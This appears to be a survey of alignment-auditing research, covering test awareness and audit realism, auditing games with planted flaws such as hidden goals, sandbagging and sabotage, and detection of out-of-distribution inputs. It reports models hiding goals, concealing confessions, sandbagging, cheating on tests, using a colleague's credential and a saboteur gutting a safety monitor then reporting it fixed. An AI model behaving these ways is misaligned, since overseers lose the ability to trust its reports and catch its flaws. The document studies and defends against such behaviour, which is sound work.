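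Auditors can try to remove the second kind of cue without changing the test, but removing the first kind often means removing the temptation the audit is meant to examine. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does little harm if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too.

There is some evidence that models sometimes suspect real users of testing them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave two Claude models the opening messages of real conversations in which people had made harmful requests. In about 1% of cases, the models said that this might be a test. But many alignment audits concern situations that models currently rarely or never face in real use, so nobody can compare how often models suspect a test in those audits with how often they do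 in real use.

### Two ways to measure it

One measure is spoken suspicion, the share of transcripts in which the target's messages or visible reasoning mention that it may be in a test. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 36.3% when it could reason first and 26.5% when it could not.

If the flagged statements are genuine, this share is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Rolling back the conversation can make the bound looser. An auditor that rolls back the conversation whenever the target voices suspicion will eventually get a branch where it voices none, but the target may still suspect a test.

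The other measure is the realism win rate. A judge model, ideally the target itself, receives an audit transcript and a real one, learns that one of them is a test, and ranks them by realism. Then

realism win rate = pairings in which the audit ranks as more realistic / all pairings.

A judge that guessed at random would give a rate of about 50%. A rate of 10% means that the judge picked out the audit nine times in ten. Telling the two transcripts apart is easier than noticing a test unaided, because the judge has a real transcript for comparison and knows that one of the two is fake. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues therefore treat success at this task as closer to an upper bound on awareness of being tested.

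The result depends on the judge and on the real transcripts. In one experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the audit in 66% of pairings, while the much stronger Opus 4.7 did so in only 3%. If the real transcripts are all routine programming sessions, a judge can identify the audit just by picking the transcript with higher stakes. The researchers therefore also used a mixed set that included real conversations involving harmful requests or vulnerable users.

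### Screening the auditor's messages

Anthropic made two changes in Petri 2.0 to reduce how often the target's output expresses suspicion that it is being tested. First, it added a realism classifier, a prompted model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and returns the action for rewriting if it is too implausible. Second, it revised the seed instructions by hand. It added specific names and places, removed language that openly implied a lack of oversight, and made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious and appear later.

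On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced the rate of voiced suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model that voiced suspicion in 20% of transcripts down to about 10.5%. Anthropic revised the scenarios to lower this measure, and had no concrete evidence of how much unspoken awareness fell.

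Most misbehaviour scores stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The team read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models had overlooked the temptation, which was now surrounded by mundane material. A model that never notices the incriminating file gets the same good score as one that reads it and acts sensibly.

### Real prompts, tools and code

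Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system messages, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, and tested this in five scenarios about reward hacking. In each, a user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which is impossible to pass. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. With ten audits per scenario, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as too clean much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a richer environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

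The materials helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In a scenario where an agent could prevent its own shutdown, adding the materials left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new seed raised it to 19.3%. Showing the auditor real users' messages did not substantially improve chat audits.

The greater realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Perhaps awareness of being tested had not been affecting its behaviour in these scenarios. But the judge could still pick out two audits in three, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

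Realism may also explain why a codebase lowered cheating scores in the audits by Slater and colleagues. The codebase clearly raised the judges' realism ratings only in the reward-hacking tests with Grok 4.5 as the auditor, where cheating also fell. But when they reran Kissane's five seeds, they found no significant effect with Kissane's yes-or-no grader. If realism caused the fall, the less realistic audits had made the targets look worse than they were, which agrees with Hsu and Arnesen's findings.

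### Criticism from a copy of the target

The third attempt, by Ahlqvist and colleagues, spends more computing on each of the auditor's actions. They call it critique refinement, and its main version works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target criticises each draft for anything that suggests a test, and the auditor rewrites it.
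3. A copy of the target compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. Steps 2 and 3 happen twice for each draft.
4. The four survivors enter a knock-out tournament, again with a copy of the target as judge, and the winner goes into the audit.

The team also built DISH, a tool for auditing coding agents. It runs the target inside a real harness, such as Claude Code. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and supplies its system message, tools and automatic reminders. The auditor still writes the user's messages and invents the tool results. The table gives realism win rates for both methods. The general audits used 149 of Petri's seeds, and the coding audits used 24 seeds, 12 of them rewordings of the other 12.

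| Target | General audits, ordinary Petri | General audits, critique refinement | Coding audits, ordinary Petri | Coding audits, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement more than tripled the rate for Opus 4.8, but the model still identified the audit 93% of the time. DISH produced statistically significant gains only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and spoken suspicion stayed about the same. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target in the coding audits, but that rate was only 9% for GPT-5.5.

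Suspicious tasks explain only part of this. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from each of 50 real programming sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared the result with the original session. Both versions began with the same ordinary task, yet neither method alone reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. In a similar comparison by Souly and colleagues, the best of several earlier models picked out the simulation 62% of the time, a win rate of 38%. The set-ups differ, but newer models have probably become better at spotting simulated tool results.

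### Realism at the expense of the test

Critique refinement made the auditor follow its seed instruction less closely. On a judge model's scale from 0 to 1, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 as the target, and fell less with the other targets. The easiest way for the auditor to make an audit look like ordinary use is to omit what the audit was supposed to test. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the aim of the audit, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic. Realism still improved on seeds that the auditor followed about as closely as before.

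Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5 because its test was milder. In one scenario, the target monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 discovered that the plant was under-reporting its emissions, defied an order to stand down and sent a second alert. In the refined audit, the plant had broken no limit, nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stand down and the manager was reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and referred the reporting question to management.

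Sonnet 4.6 looked worse in another scenario, where it played the shopping assistant of an illegal online drug market. When the system message stated this openly and the user bluntly asked for MDMA, Sonnet refused nine times. In the refined version, the system message resembled that of an ordinary shop and the user wrote like a regular customer. Sonnet searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then corrected itself a turn later. This finding is valuable because real misuse may well look more like the refined version. However, it is weak evidence about evaluation awareness, because the refined version also made the harm less obvious.

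The extra computing could instead be used for more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches, which took roughly as much computing as critique refinement. The worst branch of each audit contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audits did, but it was far less realistic. Among branches that followed the seed, however, Sonnet 4.6's worst behaviour scored 0.36, almost the same as the 0.35 from refinement.

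Selecting the most realistic branch was also less effective than refinement. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits on the same set of real transcripts. The researchers chose each branch with one half of the comparisons and scored it with the other half. Using the same comparisons for both would have inflated the branches' win rate to 26%, because some branches look best by luck.

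They recommend making more attempts when the goal is to find as much misbehaviour as possible, and refining the audit when the model may be gaming the test. This seems sensible, provided someone also checks that the refined audit still tests what it was meant to test.

### The target as its own judge

In critique refinement, copies of the target help write the audit, and another copy then rates its realism. Some circularity is hard to avoid, because the aim is to find out whether this particular model can tell that the scenario is generated, and a human or another model may notice different clues. But the process might remove only the clues that the target mentions when asked, or teach the auditor a style that the target happens to rate highly.

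Ahlqvist and colleagues tested for this by swapping judges in the coding audits, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5. The win rates changed, but both methods still did better than ordinary Petri, and the combination still ranked first. A quirk of one model is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a blind spot that both models share is still possible.

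One researcher also rated spoken suspicion in 65 transcripts, without being told which method had produced each one. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the average scores of the two judge models. For every target model, they were lower for refined audits than for ordinary ones. But the sample included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so it cannot show how much suspicion all the judges missed. No person checked the realism win rates.

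Those win rates also don't rank the methods consistently. With Opus 4.7 as the target in re-created programming sessions, DISH beat ordinary Petri in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when each was compared with the real sessions, DISH won 13.6% of the time and ordinary Petri 15.8%. Transcripts can be realistic in different respects, so small differences in win rate are weak evidence that one method is more realistic than another.

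A more basic danger is that the target might deliberately give bad advice and include a sign that other copies of itself would recognise. The researchers saw no such reasoning but did not investigate the possibility. They expect that such collusion could be discovered in current models.

### Continuing a real session

Another approach does not ask the target for advice. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off real programming sessions at a suitable point and let an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the service rejects the target's own credential, and a nearby file contains a colleague's valid one.

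The original sessions had a win rate of 43% against 30 other real ones, compared with 42% for the continued sessions and 29% for audits invented from scratch. Since even genuine transcripts can fall below 50%, a win rate is easier to interpret beside such a baseline. The judge also read the genuine opening of each continued session, which must account for part of the close match, but the target saw that opening too. The target voiced possible suspicion in only five of 900 audits, compared with one of 100 untouched sessions. Kimi K3, for example, remarked that an identifier the auditor had made up looked fake.

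The target still misbehaved, using the colleague's credential in one to six of every 100 audits, depending on the model. The method works best for temptations that can plausibly arise in ordinary work, because it starts from real sessions. Few real sessions would suit an audit about an agent facing its own replacement.

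## Can auditing agents find flaws that were put there?

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in four models, but they could not tell how reliable this result was because they had no confirmed case of sabotage on which to test their judge. Every audit of a model with unknown flaws has this problem. If the auditor finds nothing, no one can tell from that result alone whether the model is sound or the auditor missed a flaw.

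Researchers get round this by planting a flaw, in an exercise they call an auditing game. They train or instruct a model to misbehave in one particular way, give it to an auditor that hasn't been told what the flaw is, and compare the auditor's findings with what they planted. The share of planted behaviours that the auditor finds estimates its sensitivity. Including sound models among the flawed ones lets researchers estimate its specificity too.

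The game is hard to repeat with human auditors because, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out, few are available and none can play again after learning the answer. An AI agent can start every run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run the same game many times and measure how much a new tool helps.

### Three agents from 2025

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) describes three agents and a test of each that uses planted behaviours.

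The first, an investigator, had to uncover the hidden goal of an altered Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this target was made. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor. The makers then trained the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the target has these odd habits because it is exploiting known errors in reward models.

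The investigator could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues then ran many investigations in parallel and had an agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

That gain is smaller than it may seem. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% of the time. Pooling many investigations did no better than this, probably because the runs tended to fail in the same way or because the combining agent didn't always recognise the right answer.

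A clean report from such an agent is weak evidence. Suppose that half of all models sent for audit have a flaw this hard to find, and that the agent never raises a false alarm. If its sensitivity is s, the chance that a model with a clean report has the flaw anyway is

(1 − s) / (2 − s).

At a sensitivity of 13%, the chance falls only from 50% to 47%. At a sensitivity of 42%, it falls to 37%, and at 90% it would fall to 9%.

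The investigator also had advantages that an auditor of a real model might lack. It relied heavily on searching the training data, which contained the invented paper. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one of its main interpretability tools helped only when researchers had trained the tool on the same data. Bricken and colleagues had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Three of four human teams had solved the game earlier, but four teams are too few for a close comparison.

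Like Bloom, the second agent takes a description of a behaviour and writes tests for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, much as Petri does, without knowing which behaviour to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten tested, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The agent also produced many transcripts that were only possibly worrying, which a person had to review.

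The three tests used different targets, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, the agent with the highest score was given the behaviour in advance, which makes its test the least like a search for unknown flaws.

### Fifty-six models with known answers

When a game has only one target, success could come from skill at auditing or luck with that target. AuditBench therefore has 56 targets, all versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every answer. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one version leans towards Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

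Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For half of the models, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 documents about invented tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked, which would have made the flaws too easy to find, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to confess. The milder method used conversations from which a model had edited out the confession. The stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before this training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations in response to about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about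 2% and 1%.

The investigator in this study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model decided whether any guess was right. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The March announcement gave this figure as about 37%, but the figures below are from the revised paper.

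| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the target model out of its usual role as an assistant. Text completion has it continue raw text with no chat format, a second tool has it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with words the auditor chose. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it in these settings. In the more successful versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results together.

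The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder method of discouraging confession, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method. On this second group, the hardest, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion, the best tool overall, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles their training.

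Allowing ten guesses per run is generous, because in a real audit somebody would have to follow up all ten, and at least nine would usually be wrong. Every target in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures sensitivity but not false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had quirks of its own before they altered it, and that an agent gets no credit for reporting one of these, even though the finding is real.

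### Why good evidence often failed to help

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent, by giving the tool's output directly to a model and asking for ten guesses. Tools that did well this way often failed to improve the agent's results. It is easier to see what goes wrong by comparing these failures with two cases in which a tool did help the agent.

One target is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version trained on documents with the milder method, the agent found this through ordinary chat in one of 16 runs. The agent then received the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features with short labels. Several labels concerned AI governance and criticism of government. The agent began asking about AI policy, noticed that the target objected to regulation of AI in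 particular, and named the behaviour in eight of 16 runs. Text completion and prefilling did better on this target, each succeeding in 15 runs when they used many prompts at once.

The other target gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everybody else. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic will see nothing unusual, and none of the interpretability tools helped. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to be Anthropic researchers. The agent then posed as staff from different AI companies and compared the answers. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations.

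In both cases, the tool gave the agent a topic to ask about, and the agent then tested it in conversation. In other runs, this process failed at several different points.

The agent often made little use of the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion with single prompts, it never did. With this single-prompt version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the many-prompt version reliably exposed in models trained on documents. With prefilling, it tended to choose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Much of the benefit of the many-prompt versions therefore seems to come from doing work that the agent did not do itself.

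A tool could also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They more often found a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often found one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). This is partly because Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which isn't among the 14 behaviours. Steering the target towards honesty by altering its internal activity did more harm, because targets often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated those faults.

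An agent could have the right evidence and still fail to interpret it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target grows increasingly cheerful. The Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

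A tool can look better in a demonstration than it is in use, because recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the evidence. Some of these failures may be specific to a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of packaging may matter less as agents improve.

### A blind trial with a human auditor

Real audits involve people, but AuditBench's did not. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortened form of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model, to see whether it would catch a model that was sabotaging the company from within, for instance while writing its research code.

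They began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. To make a saboteur, they gave this model real tasks from inside the company, told it to sabotage them, and let it plan in private notes. They then deleted the instruction and the notes and trained a model on what was left. One of the three saboteurs also learned from documents about a Claude model that turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations. None of the three was trained to hide from an audit.

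Anthropic's own version of Petri examined all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

| Model | Training | Exposed by the agent's report or averages | Bowman's estimate that it was a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Internal knowledge only | No | Below 50% |
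| Second sound model | Documents based on Anthropic's principles for Claude | No | Below 50% |
| Blatant saboteur | Programming tasks, told to do as much damage as possible | Yes | Above 97% |
| First subtle saboteur | Programming tasks and questions, told to avoid detection | No | Above 97% |
| Second subtle saboteur | Programming tasks and documents, told to avoid detection | No | Above 97% |

The models that generated the training examples for the two subtle saboteurs sometimes sabotaged openly despite their instructions, and the saboteurs learned to do the same.

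In one transcript, the blatant saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to recognise deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed. Another saboteur refused an employee's unauthorised order to release a model outside the company. Anyone judging only its actions would have praised it. But in its visible reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later.

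Bowman found most of the incriminating transcripts by reading those with the highest scores. Scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour were especially useful. He missed at least one clue. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," to continue, a subtle saboteur wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. This clue came from text completion, the method that did best in AuditBench.

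### How averages hide a few bad transcripts

The automated part of the audit had found the evidence against all three saboteurs. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But the overall report omitted the examples from the two subtle saboteurs, and their average scores were no higher than those of the sound models.

A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that a sound model has 2,100 transcripts with an average score of 3.00 for misbehaviour, and that five of them score 9. A saboteur has identical scores except that 20 transcripts score 9 and not 3. Its average rises by

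20 × (9 − 3) / 2,100 ≈ 0.06.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two such averages also has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance alone could easily produce the gap.

| Invented example | Sound model | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| Transcripts scoring 9 | 5 | 25 |

The number of very high scores clearly separates the two models only because the sound model has so few. If the sound model had 200 and the saboteur 220, the count would be no more useful than the average, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find the sabotage. The real trial was closer to this second case, because all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5, in a scattered and erratic way. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have caught every saboteur without help if it had compared them with the released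 model.

Listing each model's worst few transcripts beside its averages would be an easy improvement, but it would not help catch a model that sabotages its work only through plausible mistakes. Suppose a model deliberately fails one in 20 of the programming tasks it could have completed, so that its success rate falls from 80% to 76%. No single failure would look suspicious, so an auditor would have to compare averages, and would need nearly 900 tasks per model before the gap was twice its standard error. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents carry out this kind of investigation effectively.

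### How far the results carry over

Bowman's five correct answers are encouraging, but they come from one expert who took the test once. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. His confidence and the transcripts he found make luck an unlikely explanation, though they don't show how well another auditor would do, or how well he would do on harder targets. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than the researchers had intended, because their sabotage spread to some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

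People do much worse when the flaw is well hidden. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a particular trigger was present. The other team classified only one of the five correctly, and two when it could also train the models further, compared with an average of two and a half for random guessing.

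Planted flaws may also differ from accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually across a whole training run. They might sometimes be harder to find, since models aren't trained to conceal ordinary flaws. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% in AuditBench came from different ways of planting the same 14 behaviours, and nobody knows which, if any, resembles a natural flaw. A success rate on planted behaviours is therefore useful for comparing auditors and tools, but it can't be read as the share of real flaws that an audit will catch.

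### Later trials in 2026

Several groups have since used these games to test new tools. Much of their work is on more direct ways to get the answer out of the target.

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with known behaviours from the same starting model, then trained one small add-on that made all of them describe their own behaviour. The add-on also works on models that weren't used to train it, as long as they come from that starting model. An AuditBench agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool, but the revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion, so the lead may be slight. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, far more than the agent identified, so the agent again seems to have had evidence that it failed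 to use.

The add-on was less successful with deeper questions. On a copy of the model with the hidden goal, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two when the model answered unaided, but it never mentioned the goal that connected them. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on the two underperforming models from the sandbagging game. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. That would be a reason to investigate a model further, but the add-on did not identify what the two models were doing.

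*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares a suspect model with a reference model to find words that training has made less likely. One of its two methods did much better than earlier tools on AuditBench models trained on documents, but barely improved on the baseline for those trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the same weakness in text completion.

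Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the hidden-goal game in May with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One part of the tool turns a list of internal numbers into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. The researchers train the two parts together to make the reconstruction accurate, which rewards informative text. The text can still contain false details, so they place more trust in themes that recur.

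Agents with this tool could discover the hidden goal without access to the target's training data, which was one of the main advantages the 2025 investigator had. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read in the translated activity that this was a known reward model bias. The tool did not help agents find more of the individual biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the marking rules, because the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They adjusted the new rules until the marking model agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. The change is reasonable, but it means these success rates can't be compared directly with the 42% from 2025.

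In the same study, agents that could search only the early training documents, where the invented Oxford paper was, did better than agents that could search all of the training data. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

In October, Rosu and Wang used planted behaviours, each written into the target's system message, to train the auditor itself (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their first two attempts used simple rewards, one for transcripts that a judge found concerning and the other for naming the planted behaviour. Both went wrong because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they hadn't established.

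In the version of the training that worked, a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. Half of the training targets had no planted flaw, which was necessary to keep false alarms rare. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench. Haiku also began to vary the wording and the scenario systematically and compare the answers, instead of pressing the target to confess.

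## Detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on

Audits like Anthropic's take place before a model's release. Once a system is in use, it will receive inputs unlike any in its training or tests, and usually produce an answer anyway. An image classifier trained on cats and dogs may label a photograph of an airplane a cat and assign that label a probability above 99%. Out-of-distribution detection flags such inputs as they arrive. The "distribution" is the range of inputs the training data came from.

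In assurance, a flag means that the existing test results may not apply to that input. If the classifier was right about 95% of cats and dogs, that result is not evidence of how it will handle airplanes. A flag can also alert an operator, and flagged inputs are good candidates for the next round of tests.

Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe a way to find gaps in training data before anyone uses the system. They label each training example with a few features and record which pairs of feature values occur. In their small example, an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, labelled by hair, live birth and habitat, cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs. One missing pair is hair without live birth, so a platypus would fall outside the range the examples cover.

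The same count can compare images from two places. A classifier trained to recognise planes in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but one trained on the northern images did equally well on the southern ones. The northern images covered more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. In another experiment, adding a few images chosen to fill the gaps improved accuracy more than adding the same number chosen at random.

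### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the class with the higher logit a probability of 99.3%, whatever the picture shows.

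*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of neural network almost always gives high probabilities far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) considers multiplying an input by a factor t. Once t is large enough, the same weighted sums keep applying as it grows, so the gap between the two leading logits normally grows in proportion to t and the highest probability approaches one. With two classes and a gap of 0.5t, the highest probability is 62% at t = 1 and 99.3% at t = 10.

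Pixel values have a limited range, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely. The bigger problem for photographs is probably that training doesn't reward a classifier for learning features that don't help separate its own classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then tested it on dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats.

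### Three detectors

The simplest detector uses the highest class probability, max pₖ, and raises an alarm when it is low.

A second kind measures how far an input is from the training data in the network's internal features, the list of numbers e(x) that the network computes just before the logits. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

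Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c in the training data. The matrix Σ contains the features' variances and covariances, so a deviation counts more in a feature that normally varies little. The detector raises an alarm when d is large.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits directly:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

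Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so the detector flags inputs with high energy. Unlike the probabilities, energy depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Logits of 10 and 4 give the same highest probability as logits of 6 and 0, 99.8%, but the energies are −10 and −6. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier's highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, a subject it had not been trained on, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

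An invented example shows how the detectors can disagree. A network has two internal features. The first averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, and the second averages 0 for both. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so d is the ordinary squared distance. The logits are twice the first feature for cat and minus twice for dog. If the features are normally distributed, the thresholds let through about 95% of cats and dogs.

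| | Photo of a cat | Photo of an airplane | Alarm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 6 | |
| Logits for cat and dog | 3 and −3 | 4 and −4 | |
| Highest class probability | 0.998 | 0.9997 | below 0.85 |
| Distance d | 0.5 | 36 | above 6 |
| Energy | −3.0 | −4.0 | above −1.0 |

The classifier gives the airplane a higher probability of being a cat than it gives the actual cat. The energy score also fails to flag the airplane, because the logits don't depend on the second feature. Distance from the average cat does flag it, but only because the network happened to keep that feature, which it did not need for classification. Without it, the airplane's distance from the average cat would be zero.

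### How researchers compare detectors

Setting a detector's threshold to catch more foreign inputs also produces more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of foreign inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

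An operator has to choose one threshold, so researchers also report a measure called FPR95. They set the threshold so that the detector is right about 95% of one group of inputs, then report its error rate on the other group. Some set it to catch 95% of foreign inputs and report the share of familiar ones it wrongly flags. Liu and colleagues set it to accept 95% of familiar images and report the share of foreign ones it wrongly accepts.

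Detectors can rank differently on the two measures. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, Liu and colleagues found that replacing class probability with energy cut the share of foreign images missed from 51% to 33%, averaged over six collections. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the collection of house numbers, the share missed fell from 48% to 36%, but the AUROC got slightly worse.

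### Clearly foreign inputs and near misses

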